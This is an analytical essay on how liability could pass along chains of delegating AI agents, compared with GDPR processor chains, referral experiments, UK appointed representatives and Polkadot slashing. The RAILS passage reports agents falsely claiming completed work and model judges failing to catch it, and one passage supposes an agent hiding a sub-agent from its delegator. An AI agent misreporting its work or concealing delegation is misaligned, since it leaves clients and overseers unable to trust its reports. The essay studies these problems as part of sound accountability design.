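### Recursive liability in *Intelligent AI Delegation*

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes assigning liability one link at a time along a chain of AI agents. In a chain of three, the first agent has no contract with the last, so the middle agent verifies the last agent's work, answers for it to the first agent, and seeks repayment from the last agent if the work proves defective. The same procedure applies at every further link, and no agent can escape responsibility by blaming a subcontractor.

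In the valve case, the vetter would verify the examiner's findings before using them, then deliver its report with signed evidence for each part. The purchasing agent would check the vetter's own work and check that the vetter had verified the examiner's. During the work, the vetter would send signed summaries of how the examiner was doing, perhaps with a quality score. This suits a vetter that wants to keep the examiner secret from the purchasing agent. The purchasing agent is then in effect monitoring the vetter's ability to monitor, which Tomašev and colleagues suggest a trusted third party could certify.

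A signature establishes who made a claim, but the claim may still be false. *RAILS*, a proposed clearing system for commerce between AI agents, sorts evidence into six classes. The lowest is an agent's unsigned statement about its own work, and the next lowest is a signed one. Its tests also suggest that a sign-off provides little assurance if the vetter only reads the examiner's report. In June 2026, nine language models judged reports in which an agent claimed to have completed a task. When the agent's own statement was the only evidence, the models approved between 0 and 96.7 percent of the defective work. The four that approved none of it also rejected at least half of the legitimate work.

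Some of those reports came in matched pairs with the same wording, one honest and one false. No model approved the honest reports more often than the false ones. A more capable model would have done no better, because nothing in the text distinguished the two. To verify the examiner's findings, the vetter would have to check a source outside the report, such as by asking the laboratory named on a certificate whether it had issued the certificate.

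Liability does not give an agent the skill to choose other agents well. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can be competent at its own task without knowing enough to judge other agents. They suggest that such an agent consult an outside verifier before it delegates, though the verifier is another agent it has to choose.

The framework backs these duties with deposits. An agent puts up a stake before it starts, and its work counts as successful unless the delegator challenges it within a fixed period and posts a matching bond. If the two can't settle the dispute automatically, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides it. An error that is found after the period ends affects only the agent's reputation.

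These deadlines can stop liability from passing down the chain. Suppose each delegator has 14 days to challenge the work it receives, and the vetter delivers its report ten days after getting the examiner's findings. If the purchasing agent challenges the report on the last possible day, the vetter's own deadline for challenging the examiner passed ten days earlier, so the vetter bears the whole loss. This risk gives the vetter more reason to choose its examiner carefully, but also a reason to charge more. If a forgery stayed hidden until the valves leaked, every deadline would have passed and no agent would lose its stake.

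### Liability firebreaks

A person who gives a task to an AI assistant can't reasonably audit an agent five handoffs away. Tomašev and colleagues worry that nobody will end up accountable in a long chain, and they suggest writing "liability firebreaks" into contracts. At a firebreak, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human client to renew its authority. Irreversible tasks, such as financial trades, need stricter firebreaks than tasks like drafting an email.

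This is a sensible choice for an agent with enough money. A purchasing agent that knows its vetter well will accept the liability, and one that has doubts will ask. But an agent with $500 can lose only $500 per failure, or $38 per job on average, even if nobody in the chain checks anything. It will probably accept liability for a $10,000 loss rather than wait a day for an answer. The agents least able to cover the client's loss are therefore the most willing to accept liability for it, so a firebreak should let an agent accept liability only if it has enough collateral or insurance.

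Tomašev and colleagues also leave unclear what happens below the firebreak. They call the accepted liability "non-transitive". If this means that the purchasing agent gives up its own claim against the vetter, the chain returns to single liability and the vetter has no reason to check. If the purchasing agent keeps its claim, the client gains a guarantor and the vetter still has $9,000 to lose. The second reading fits the rest of the framework better, because every agent in it seeks repayment from the next.

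Stopping to ask also has drawbacks. The manufacturer probably knows less about document examiners than the vetter does. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them carelessly, and that a person can end up in a chain merely to absorb liability. If approval also transferred the risk to the client, agents would have a reason to ask often and explain little. A contract could prevent this by keeping the agent liable for its choice of sub-agents even after the client approves the handoff.

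### Baxi's weakest-link rule

Baxi approaches chains by restricting who may take part. Each agent's robustness audits give it a tier, and Definition 14 gives a chain the tier of its lowest member:

$$f_{\text{chain}}(A_1, \dots, A_m) = \min_{j}\, f(R(A_j))$$

$R(A_j)$ stands for the robustness scores of agent $A_j$, and $f$ converts them into a tier. If the purchasing agent is in tier 4, the vetter in tier 3 and the examiner in tier 1, the chain may carry out only tier 1 tasks. The rule stops an unsuitable chain before the work begins, so unlike a penalty, it doesn't depend on anyone having money to pay or detecting a failure.

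The formula does not depend on the chain's length. If each agent independently spoils 2 percent of jobs, a chain of two spoils about 4 percent and a chain of ten about 18 percent, yet both chains have the same tier if their weakest members have the same tier. Stepwise liability handles length better, at least among agents that can pay, because the first agent in a longer chain faces more claims.

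The rule is also unclear about what counts as a task. If the vetter asks another agent to examine a single certificate, that could be a small tier 1 task or part of a tier 3 task. If it is a tier 1 task, an agent could split a demanding job into easy pieces and give them to agents that would never qualify for the whole job. If it is part of a tier 3 task, one low-tier helper with a trivial role would disqualify all the other agents.

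Baxi uses the definition to argue that agents with different weaknesses gain nothing by forming a cartel. According to the paper's Proposition 2, the group can't reach a higher tier than its weakest member, however it routes its tasks. This claim is too strong, because a route need not include every member. A group with one agent in tier 1 and two in tier 3 can leave out the weak agent and accept tier 3 tasks. The definition ensures that no chain outranks the weakest agent *in that chain*, provided the agents disclose the chain. If a vetter secretly consulted a cheap examiner, the chain would appear to have no examiner.

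Baxi makes a delegator liable for its sub-agent but doesn't explain how the penalties combine when the sub-agent delegates again. Liability is stacked if each agent is liable separately and none can recover its penalty from another. In a chain of three agents, a contract with a $10,000 penalty could then use up $30,000 of their combined penalty caps. The demonstration code uses single liability, charging only the agent that accepted the contract.

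### Finding out which agent was at fault

Under stepwise liability, an agent's liability depends on what it promised. Suppose the purchasing agent asks the vetter whether the certificates are genuine, but the vetter asks the examiner only whether they are complete. If the examiner correctly answers that they are, it has kept its promise and owes nothing, and the vetter bears the loss that its instructions caused. But stepwise liability works only if somebody can later prove what each agent asked the next one to do.

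*RAILS*, by two authors at the company Evolutionairy AI, proposes preserving that evidence in the obligations that both agents sign at every handoff. A cryptographic fingerprint identifies each obligation in the chain, and the system decides separately whether each one was met. The record shows the delegator's choice, its terms, the standard of evidence the delegator required, and how the work turned out.

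The proposal illustrates the problem with a logistics agent that has to book freight below a maximum fee. It hands the search to a broker agent, which hands the booking to a carrier agent. The carrier agent commits to a port slot above the maximum fee, and the booking is hard to undo. The port did nothing wrong, so an ordinary complaint against the seller would fail. With signed obligations, an investigator could check whether the broker agent had passed on the fee limit. The carrier agent broke its instructions if the limit was passed on, and otherwise the broker agent made the mistake.

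It is harder to show that the broker agent chose its carrier agent carelessly. A single failure proves little, because carefully chosen examiners also fail at 2 percent of their jobs. A long record is more informative. Suppose a marketplace investigates any vetter with five or more failures in a hundred delegated jobs. If failures are independent, it will catch about 88 percent of the vetters that hire blindly and wrongly investigate about 5 percent of those that choose carefully. That may be accurate enough to decide whom to hire next, but not to decide who should pay for one batch of valves.

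*RAILS* acknowledges several limits. It decides from evidence and can't guarantee that the evidence matches what happened. A verifier can honestly disclose what it relied on and still reach the wrong verdict. If an agent misunderstands its client and writes the wrong task into an obligation, the work can pass every later check against that task. The proposal leaves assigning fault along a chain to future work, and its tests of language models cover individual claims that work was completed, not disputes between agents in a chain.

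### Why developers may build in too many handoffs

So far the length of the chain has been fixed, but somebody decides how many times the work is delegated. Hoshino's *The Price of Over-Delegation*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, models that decision. Each handoff between AI agents can lose context, add auditing work and blur responsibility. Developers benefit from dividing the work, but these problems may fall only partly on them.

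In the model, a regulator first sets a liability share $\gamma$, the fraction of handoff costs that developers must bear. The developers then choose where to divide a sequence of steps between agents. Hoshino proves that developers create more handoffs than is best for society whenever the share is below 1.

A much simpler version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose $n$ handoffs bring developers a benefit of $1{,}000 \ln n$ dollars, so each extra handoff adds less than the one before, and each handoff costs society $100. Developers choose $n$ to maximise

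$$1{,}000 \ln n - 100\,\gamma\, n$$

which gives $n = 10/\gamma$. If they bear the full cost, they choose ten handoffs, which is also best for society. If they bear half, they choose twenty. The extra ten handoffs bring $693 in benefits but cost $1,000, a net loss of $307.

Liability can also be too high. If stacked penalties made developers bear twice the true cost, they would choose only five handoffs, and society would lose $193 because too little work would reach specialists.

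Somebody has to trace the costs of each handoff and collect the money, and Hoshino assumes that this enforcement is costly. A share of 1 may therefore not be the regulator's best choice. The best share is the one at which a slight increase would add as much to enforcement costs as it saves by discouraging excess handoffs.

In the simple version, suppose enforcing a share of γ costs $100 × γ. The best share is then about 0.92. At that share, developers choose about eleven handoffs, and the excess wastes only about $4. Raising the share to 1 would save that $4 but add more than $8 in enforcement costs. If enforcement cost half as much, the best share would rise to about 0.95 and the waste would fall to about $1.10.

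Hoshino finds a similar pattern in the full model, where the loss that remains under the best share grows with the square of the enforcement cost. Halving that cost would therefore cut the remaining loss to about a quarter. This supports keeping cheap, reliable records of who delegated what, since they would reduce this loss as well as clerical work.

The liability share here governs how often developers divide the work. The simple version doesn't account for how well they choose the agents that receive it, so a developer that made exactly ten handoffs, all to the first agents it found, would count as behaving perfectly.

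### Chains in European data protection law

The European Union already applies a form of stepwise liability to companies that handle personal data for others. Under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data for the controller. Delegation between AI agents can easily raise data protection problems because, as Gabison and Xian note, the client may not have authorised the agent to share the client's information. In the valve case, the supplier files might contain the names and signatures of factory inspectors. The manufacturer would then probably be the controller, and the companies running the three agents would be processors.

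Article 28 requires a controller to use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees" that they will protect the data properly. A processor that brings in another must impose the same data protection duties on it by contract. If the other processor fails in those duties, the initial processor "shall remain fully liable to the controller" (*Article 28 processor*). That sentence makes no exception for an initial processor that chose the other processor carefully. The company running the purchasing agent would be liable to the manufacturer for a leak at the vetter's company, and would rely on its own contract to get the money back.

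In July 2024, six years after the GDPR took effect, the Danish data protection authority still considered it unclear how far down a chain of processors a controller had to check. A controller with a fully liable processor might conclude that it need not look beyond that processor. The authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is responsible for the law's consistent application, and the EDPB answered in its *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024).

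According to the opinion, a controller should always have the name, address and contact person of every processor in the chain readily available, however low the risk. It must also verify that all of them offer sufficient guarantees, although it can check less thoroughly when the risk is low. The initial processor should propose suitable sub-processors, but the controller makes the final decision about each one and remains responsible for that decision.

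These duties could become very burdensome if the controller had to carry them all out itself. Suppose the initial processor uses five sub-processors, each of those uses five more, and each of those uses another five. The chain then has 155 sub-processors. Keeping a list of them is manageable, but testing each one at $150 would cost $23,250.

The EDPB therefore lets a controller rely on information from its processor and add to it where it seems incomplete or wrong. This resembles the use of signed reports in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, except that the law also specifies when the client should check the reports. The controller doesn't have to ask routinely for the contracts between processors, but it must decide case by case whether it needs to see them. For riskier data, the law firm Freshfields' *EDPB opinion accountability of controllers in data processing chains* lists further measures,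 such as verifying and documenting those contracts.

Article 28 gives the processor a financial reason to choose its sub-processors well and gives the controller a separate duty to check them. The controller's duty can help when the processor has too little money to be worth suing, because that duty doesn't depend on the processor's assets. But the processor and the controller may each rely on the other's checks, and a processor that expects the controller to accept whatever it reports has less reason to report carefully.

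The opinion warns that a controller may still be responsible for unlawful processing even if it verified its processors as Article 28 requires. A manufacturer that had checked everyone properly could therefore still be responsible for a data leak at the examiner's company, three handoffs away. The opinion doesn't cover compensation for the people whose data a processor misuses.

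## Evidence on whether liable people and firms choose more carefully

A penalty might lead a delegator to choose a better sub-agent, or only to watch its sub-agent more closely afterwards. Either response reduces failures, so a study that only counts failures can't show which one occurred.

An experiment can separate more careful choice from closer supervision by changing the delegator's stake after it has chosen. Suppose some purchasing agents pick a vetter expecting to pay for its failures, then learn they won't have to. Others never expect to pay. Neither group has a financial reason to supervise, so if the first group's vetters fail less often, that group must have chosen better ones. Economists have tried versions of this with people who recommend borrowers and workers.

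### A loan experiment in South Africa

For *Referrals* (2015), Bryan, Karlan and Zinman worked with Opportunity Finance South Africa, a lender in KwaZulu-Natal. Its loans averaged about 3,500 rand ($400), typically ran for nine months and required no collateral. Between February 2008 and July 2009, the lender gave 4,408 of its borrowers a card to pass to one person who might want a loan. Borrowers earned a bonus if the referral succeeded. For most of the study, the bonus was 100 rand, about a day's wage.

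The lender randomly assigned the condition for earning the bonus. Some cards promised it if the lender approved the friend's application, and others only if the friend repaid on time. After approving a friend's loan, the lender phoned the referrer and unexpectedly offered better terms to half the referrers in each group. In that half, referrers whose bonus depended on repayment received it at once, so they no longer gained anything if the friend repaid. Those who had already earned a bonus for the approval could now earn another 100 rand if the friend repaid.

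Only 430 borrowers referred anyone, and the lender approved 245 of the people they referred. The table shows the share of loans to those 245 people that the lender eventually wrote off.

| Bonus promised when choosing a friend | No bonus at stake after approval | Bonus at stake until repayment |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 15.5% | 4.7% |
| For repayment | 18.8% | 9.2% |

A bonus that was still at stake after approval cut write-offs by about 10 percentage points in both rows. The referrers probably pressured their friends or helped them, because sharing the bonus could not have had so large an effect. Even the smaller estimates imply that friends repaid about 500 rand more on the average loan, five times the bonus. When an agent delegates work, supervision would be the equivalent of this pressure.

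Promising referrers a bonus for repayment did not lead them to choose better borrowers. Write-offs were slightly higher among the friends they chose under that promise, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The left-hand column is the cleaner test of how carefully referrers chose, because none of those referrers still had a bonus at stake. In the right-hand column, a referrer promised a bonus for repayment might have picked a friend who was easy to pressure instead of one likely to repay unprompted. A liable purchasing agent could similarly hire a mediocre vetter whose work is easy to inspect. Bryan and colleagues found no sign that referrers chose friends this way, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule it out.

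The evidence about choice is imprecise too. In the left-hand column, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall in write-offs of 10.7 percentage points to a rise of 17.5. Better choosing could therefore have reduced write-offs as much as later pressure did without showing up in an experiment with 245 loans. Pooling all four groups narrows the interval to between a 4-point fall and a 12-point rise, but assumes that the friends chosen under the two promises respond equally to pressure.

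Referrers seem to have tried to choose well. The paper's estimates imply that relatives made up about 32 percent of the people referred for an approval bonus and 22 percent of those referred for a repayment bonus, with colleagues and fellow churchgoers taking their place. But the lender was already using its own credit scores and those of outside credit bureaus, and the referrers may have known nothing useful that the scores had missed. The lender approved about 55 percent of referred applicants and 23 percent of walk-in applicants. Referrers may well have known who was creditworthy, or borrowers with good credit may have friends with good credit.

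The bonus led referrers to press their friends to repay, but not to choose more carefully whom they referred. Its small size next to the loan does not easily explain this difference, because cutting the chance of default by 10 percentage points was worth only about 10 rand to a referrer whether it came from a better choice or from pressure. Choosing well must have been harder than pressing a friend to pay, or less effective once the lender had done its own screening.

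### A hiring experiment in Kolkata

Beaman and Magruder (2012), in *Who Gets the Job Referral?*, designed an experiment in which the recommender could influence the outcome only by choosing well. In 2009 they recruited 561 men door to door in a residential area on the edge of Kolkata. Each man received 135 rupees ($3), more than a typical day's income there, for answering a survey and solving four puzzles about arranging coloured squares. He could then earn a fee by returning with a male friend or relative who would be good at the puzzles.

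The researchers offered some men a fixed fee of 60, 80 or 110 rupees, and others 60 rupees plus a bonus of up to 20 or up to 50 rupees, depending on how well the recruit did. When a recommender and his recruit arrived, the researchers told both of them that the recommender would get the full bonus however the recruit scored. The recommender therefore had no reason to coach his recruit or offer him a share of the bonus for a good score.

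The larger bonus made the men about 7 percentage points less likely to bring a relative (about 15 percent did so under fixed fees) and about 8 points more likely to bring a colleague. The shift was similar to the one in South Africa. On average, though, the recruits did not score better.

The average combines different results for good and bad puzzle solvers. Under fixed fees, men who had done well brought recruits who were hardly better than anyone else's. Under the larger bonus, each standard deviation in a recommender's own score went with a further 0.37 standard deviations in his recruit's score. The estimates imply that the bonus raised the recruit's score by about 0.29 standard deviations when the recommender was one standard deviation above average.

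The good puzzle solvers apparently knew which of their acquaintances were able, but used this knowledge only when they were paid to. While the recruits were working, the researchers asked each recommender how many puzzles his recruit would solve. Recruits whom the good solvers expected to get a perfect score did about 0.8 standard deviations better than those they expected to solve none. The weaker solvers' predictions were almost useless. The experiment cannot rule out that the weaker solvers also knew fewer able people.

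The good solvers' recruits still had an advantage after Beaman and Magruder controlled for age, education, occupation, income and scores on two standard tests of cognitive ability, so an employer could not easily have found the same recruits without help. Choice may have mattered more in Kolkata than in South Africa because the Kolkata employer did no screening of its own, and a well-informed recommender could therefore add information it lacked.

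This is the best evidence among these studies that a stake in the outcome can improve the choice itself, but the improvement may not extend to the valve case. The purchasing agent hands over the vetting because it is bad at judging safety paperwork, so it resembles the weaker puzzle solvers, who also changed whom they brought but got no better results. A penalty might make the agent switch vetters without making it any better at telling good ones from bad.

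The bonus also affected who made a recommendation. About 72 percent of the men returned with someone. Under the larger bonus, a man whose own score was one standard deviation higher was about 16 percentage points more likely to return with someone, but the fixed fees did not produce this pattern. A penalty could similarly improve the average choice, without any delegator learning to choose better, if delegators that can't judge sub-agents stopped delegating.

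More than a quarter of the men brought nobody, and those who did return were not a random sample, which could bias the results. Beaman and Magruder correct for this by using rainfall, which kept some men at home but shouldn't have affected puzzle scores indoors. A simpler analysis that counts a missing recruit as solving no puzzles gives similar results. The men offered the larger bonus happened to score somewhat worse on the puzzles themselves, but a man's score is only weakly linked to his recruit's, so this probably matters little.

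### Garment workers who vouch for relatives

In both experiments the recommender could gain money but not lose any. Heath (2018), in *Why Do Firms Hire Using Referrals?*, studied Bangladeshi garment factories, where a worker who recommends a poor recruit may miss a raise. Heath argues that factories use referrals mainly to make recruits work hard, and rejects the explanation that referrals help factories find hidden talent.

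The case for making a delegator liable when its sub-agent has little money resembles the case for penalizing a garment worker's referrer. A factory can't fully observe how hard a sewing-machine operator works, because somebody has to inspect the garments by hand. It can punish poor work with low pay, but it can't go below the minimum wage, and an unhappy worker can leave for another factory. If an experienced relative recommended her, the factory can also withhold the relative's raise. The relative then has a reason to make her work hard, and the family can make her repay the loss later.

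*Why do Firms Hire using Referrals?* (Heath, 2012), a draft of the same study, uses a 2009 survey of 972 garment workers living outside Dhaka, who recalled their wages and jobs month by month. In the draft, 32 percent had got their current job through a referral, but the figure in the published version is 35 percent, according to a summary in Japanese, *途上国の労働市場で紹介が頻繁に利用されるのはなぜか* (Makino, 2018). Many recruits lived in the same extended-family compound as the person who recommended them, so Heath could match the two workers' wage histories.

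If a factory punishes referrers for poor recruits, a referrer's wage and their recruit's wage should move together while both work there. In the draft, when one worker's wage rose by 10 percent relative to its usual level, the other's rose by 1.2 percent more than it would have for two members of a compound who worked together without a referral. This estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. The effect is larger in a second comparison that uses only factories with a matched pair, but the draft reports it as 1.9 percent in the text and 4.7 percent in the table.

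Other findings suggest that the stake mattered mostly after hiring. Referred recruits had 0.67 fewer years of schooling and 0.59 fewer years of experience than their colleagues in the same factory. Over their first year, their wages rose about 4.6 percentage points more and also became more spread out. Heath interprets this as a sign that factories were rewarding effort. If factories had used referrals to identify talent, they would have had more to learn about the workers hired without one, and those workers' wages should have spread out more.

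About 60 percent of recruits started on the same production team as the person who recommended them, which would make supervision easy. When Heath asked workers whether they knew anyone they would refuse to recommend because she would be a bad worker, only 7 percent said yes. This suggests that careful selection played only a small part, although people may be reluctant to speak badly of their relatives.

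Nobody assigned these referrals at random, and the wages of two relatives might move together for reasons the survey missed, even though Heath controls for the machines they used and the positions they held. No factory had a written rule that docked a referrer's pay, but workers described an informal understanding that a bad recruit makes the referrer look bad.

If Heath is right, holding one person responsible for another can lead firms to hire people who look less qualified. A factory accepts a recruit with little schooling because somebody it trusts will lose money if she performs badly. Similarly, a client might let a liable purchasing agent use a vetter with little experience. Someone comparing vetters' qualifications could then conclude that liability had made selection worse, even if fewer jobs failed.

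### How closely a referral resembles delegation

A referrer who gets a 100 rand bonus if a loan is repaid has as much to gain from repayment as one who is paid 100 rand now and must return it after a default. But people risk nothing by accepting a bonus, whereas a penalty can make them refuse to recommend anyone, and it works only on those who have something to lose. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people respond to a stake than of how many would still delegate if failure could cost them money.

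A larger difference is that the referrers relied on what they already knew about their friends and did not have to pay for a trial, whereas the purchasing agent's test on old files costs money and produces new information. The Kolkata results show that some people will use what they know if it pays them to. They do not show whether people would also buy information they lack, which matters most for a delegator choosing among strangers.

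The referrers also didn't hand over any work of their own. They suggested a person, and the lender or employer then decided whether to lend to or hire that person. In delegation, the client may never see the sub-agent, in which case nobody else's screening can make up for a careless choice. Careful choice by a delegator could therefore be more valuable than the South African results suggest.

In both experiments, personal loyalty conflicted with choosing well, and the bonus worked partly by making it expensive to favour a relative. A purchasing agent has no relatives, but it might favour a vetter that its own developer sells or that pays it a commission. A penalty could be quite effective against this kind of favouritism, since the agent may already know of a better vetter.

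### Appointed representatives in the UK

British financial regulation provides evidence about firms that are legally responsible for others. A business can sell many financial services without being authorised if an authorised firm accepts responsibility for it. The business is called an "appointed representative" and the authorised firm is called its "principal". Here the principal is the delegator and the representative is the sub-agent, whereas in agency law the principal is the client.

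The arrangement began in 1986, mainly to let self-employed salespeople work for insurers and similar companies. It later spread to mortgage networks, asset managers, and vets and dentists who help customers obtain finance or insurance. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Improving the Appointed Representatives regime* (2021), about 40,000 representatives operated under about 3,600 principals. Some principals had thousands of representatives, while just over half had only one.

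The law treats a principal as having done anything its representative does in the business the principal has accepted. As the regulator describes the rule, careful selection is no defence. The regulator found that when customers were harmed, it was often because principals had not vetted representatives adequately before appointing them and had controlled them poorly afterwards, even though this liability would seem to give principals good reason to vet. The regulator's reviews of general insurance in 2016 and investment management in 2019 had already found serious failings in oversight.

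These findings show that legal responsibility does not guarantee careful selection. Neither they nor the regulator's statistics show whether selection would be better or worse without it, or by how much.

The best-known figure, from the paper's summary, is that principals generate 50 to 400 percent more complaints and supervisory cases than other authorised firms. The paper's detailed analysis gives that range for supervisory cases alone, counted per firm. A principal's count can include its representatives' problems as well as its own. If every business caused the same number of cases, a principal with one representative would have 100 percent more than a firm with none, and a principal with the average of about 11 would have 1,100 percent more. This is only a rough guide, because most representatives are probably smaller than an authorised firm, but counting several businesses as one could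 account for the whole difference.

Comparing complaints per £1 million of revenue is fairer, because a principal with more business should receive more complaints. By this measure, principals still generally did worse than other firms. The gap was widest among small principals, though the smallest mortgage intermediaries were an exception. The Financial Conduct Authority cautions that complaints can be about anything from slow service to misleading advice, and that the figures leave out firms that don't serve retail customers.

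The regulator also found that principals and representatives accounted for 61 percent of the value of claims on the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which pays customers when a financial firm can't. Their share was about £670 million of the £1.1 billion in claims from 2018 to the first half of 2019. It is impossible to say whether 61 percent is high without knowing how much of the relevant business these firms did. The figure also combines a principal's own failures with those of its representatives.

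All the principals in these comparisons were liable, so the comparisons don't show what happens without liability. Suppose 100 representatives would cause ten serious losses a year if their principals weren't liable, and liability cuts this to six. If 100 directly authorised firms cause three, the representatives still cause twice as many, even though liability has prevented four. But it's also possible that careless firms become principals because they can earn money from other people's sales, and that liability does nothing to restrain them.

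### Why liable principals might vet badly

The regulator says this is partly because many principals did not understand what they were responsible for. A penalty can't affect a firm's choice if the firm doesn't know the penalty applies. That lack of understanding is plausible for a small firm with one representative, but harder to believe of a network with hundreds.

Fee income could explain why even a well-informed principal would appoint representatives it hadn't vetted. In the valve case, the purchasing agent pays a vetter and needs only one. A principal may instead collect a fee from each representative and can appoint as many as it likes, so it loses income whenever it turns a candidate away.

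The earlier model is easy to adapt to this. Let $F$ be the fee that a representative pays, after the principal's costs of serving it. As before, $q$ is the share of unqualified candidates, $b$ their chance of failure, $c$ the cost of a check, $L$ the penalty and $d$ the chance of detection. A check changes the principal's decision only when the candidate is unqualified. It then avoids an expected penalty of $dLb$ but gives up the fee. For a principal that would otherwise appoint every applicant, checking pays when

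$$q\,(dLb - F) > c$$

In the earlier example, with amounts in pounds, a fifth of candidates are unqualified and fail 30 percent of the time, a check costs £150, and each failure brings a £10,000 penalty. The principal will check only if the fee is below £2,250. If the fee is above £3,000, it will appoint a candidate it knows to be unqualified. If only half of all failures are discovered, it stops checking once the fee reaches £750.

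There was little evidence in 2021 to test this explanation. The regulator did not know how much most representatives earned or paid, and it proposed that principals report any commissions and flat fees. Just over half of principals had a single representative, so income from large numbers of representatives can't be the usual reason for poor vetting, though a few large networks could still account for much of the harm. The high complaint rates at small principals also fit this explanation poorly. A better test would compare the failures of representatives that pay high and low fees for similar business.

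Weak enforcement has somewhat more support. Before the reforms, principals told the regulator little more about a representative than its name, contact details, legal status, starting date and general market. They also reported complaints as a single total for themselves and all their representatives. The regulator would therefore have struggled to spot or penalise a bad appointment. Customers could still complain to the principal, but a customer who bought an unsuitable pension might not realise it for years.

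Later events are a partial test, because the regulator began to examine appointments more closely while principals' basic legal responsibility stayed the same. HM Treasury's *The Appointed Representatives Regime* (2025), a policy statement from the UK finance ministry, reports that this scrutiny "has driven an increase in the quality of due diligence". If so, principals checked more carefully because the regulator was watching, not because their liability had changed. But the Treasury does not quantify the improvement. The regulator had also issued new rules and written to every principal about its duties, so better understanding may partly explain the change.

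The compensation scheme could weaken liability because it pays the customers of a principal that has run out of money. A principal with few assets can collect fees for years and leave the scheme with the losses. The 61 percent figure fits this account but can't confirm it. The scheme receives claims only against firms that couldn't pay, so the figure leaves out every principal that compensated customers itself. The high complaint rates at small principals also fit if small firms have less to lose, but the regulator suggests that they may just be worse at resolving problems.

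The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the problem is high fees, a larger penalty would help as long as principals can pay it, but it would have no effect on a principal that is nearly insolvent. For those firms, the regulator asked in 2021 whether it should introduce or strengthen financial requirements to reflect the harm that their representatives might cause. If the main problem is that nobody notices bad appointments, better information might be enough.

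### The 2022 rules and the plan for a permission

The regulator first proposed more reporting and clearer duties. Its 2021 proposals would have required principals to give 60 days' notice before appointing a representative, explain why they wanted to appoint it, and say whether it had previously worked under another principal and why it was moving. The notice period would have given the regulator time to ask how the principal had established that the representative was solvent and suitable. Principals would also have had to report complaints separately for each representative.

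New rules took effect on December 8, 2022. According to the Treasury, they clarify how principals must oversee representatives and require principals to have adequate systems, controls and resources. Principals now regularly report each representative's business, revenue and complaints, and the regulator uses this information to decide which firms to investigate.

The regulator had said in advance that it would judge success by a fall in complaints and, in the long run, in supervisory cases against principals. It warned that cases might rise at first because it would be looking harder. An early rise or fall in cases would therefore not show whether principals were vetting more or less.

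Between 2021 and August 2025, the number of representatives fell 15 percent to about 34,000, and the number of principals fell by a third to 2,400. The regulator had expected roughly 10 percent of both to leave. Some principals may have decided that proper oversight cost more than it was worth, as expected in theory when responsibility becomes more expensive. But the totals don't show whether the careless ones left. The average principal also now oversees about 14 representatives, up from 11.

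In the same month, the Treasury announced a plan to require firms to obtain the regulator's permission before acting as a principal. Until then, any authorised firm could appoint representatives without separate approval. The Treasury argues that a firm can be fit to sell financial services itself but badly equipped to oversee others. Similarly, in the Kolkata experiment, a stake in the outcome helped only those who could judge other people's ability. Requiring permission would test for that ability directly, which liability cannot do.

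The regulator could limit a permission to the kinds and numbers of representatives that a firm seems able to handle, and could later change or withdraw it. But firms that already had representatives would not have to apply, so the entry test would miss the principals whose conduct led to the plan and would mostly affect newcomers. The plan would probably require amending the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000.

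The plan also addresses a gap in principals' liability. A principal is liable only for the regulated business it has agreed to accept. If a representative sells something else, the customer often can't complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. A principal can therefore reduce its liability by accepting a narrow range of business, and it has less reason to ask what else a representative might sell.

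One remedy would have been to make principals responsible for all of a representative's regulated business. The Treasury had asked for views on this in a consultation that drew 38 responses, many from firms that use representatives. Some respondents warned that firms would appoint fewer representatives or stop appointing them. They had an interest in saying so, but we would also expect this response if principals take liability seriously when deciding whether to delegate.

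The Treasury instead proposes to let the ombudsman investigate the representative directly when the principal isn't responsible. This would give customers somewhere to complain, though they may recover little from a representative with few assets. It would give the principal no new reason to check, before appointing a representative, whether that representative is likely to act outside the agreed business.

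## Blockchain staking, where delegators lost money for a bad choice

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, without a central operator. On a proof-of-stake blockchain, computers called validators check the transactions and vote on which version of the record is final. The weight of a validator's vote depends on its stake, the number of the network's tokens pledged to it. Most token holders don't want to run a server day and night, so many networks let them pledge their tokens to someone else's validator. Those holders share the validator's earnings, after its commission.

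The token holder is the delegator here, and the validator is its sub-agent. The clients are roughly the people who rely on the network to record their payments, although they never asked any particular token holder to do anything. They have a lot to lose from badly chosen validators, because validators with more than a third of the votes can stop the network from finalising transactions.

Some networks slash a validator that breaks the rules, taking away part of its stake. If its delegators share the loss, they are strictly liable for the validator they chose. The network's software already controls the staked tokens, so it can collect the penalty automatically.

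The software can often establish the offence too. If a validator on the Polkadot network signs two conflicting votes in the same round, the signatures are the evidence, and someone only has to submit them. *Slashing mechanisms*, a design note for Polkadot by Cevallos, proposed paying about a tenth of the slash to the first person to submit them. For this kind of offence, detection is close to certain and nobody has to argue about which agent was at fault.

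Automatic penalties can also hit agents that did nothing wrong. Polkadot chooses its validators about once a day in an election, and outside operators calculate the result and submit it with a deposit. On June 30, 2026, after 67 validators were removed, no result could reach the software's minimum score. The software rejected every submission and took the deposits of two operators that had calculated the result honestly, according to *[2026-06-30] Staking Election Stall PostMortem* (2026). The election stalled for three days, and one of the operators got its deposit back through a public vote.

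### What Polkadot's backers stood to lose

Polkadot's token is the DOT, and its backers are called nominators. A nominator lists the validators it trusts, and the election decides which of them its DOT will support. Until July 2026, nominators shared any slash in proportion to the stake they had behind the offending validator. The slash could be anything from 0.01 to 100 percent, according to Polkadot's *Offenses and Slashes*. If $x$ out of $n$ validators sign conflicting votes or blocks, each loses this fraction of the stake behind it:

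$$\min\left\{\left(\frac{3x}{n}\right)^2,\ 1\right\}$$

The table applies the formula to a nominator with 10,000 DOT behind one of the offenders.

| Offenders among 100 validators | Slash | Nominator's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09% | 9 DOT |
| 5 | 2.25% | 225 DOT |
| 20 | 36% | 3,600 DOT |
| 34 | 100% | 10,000 DOT |

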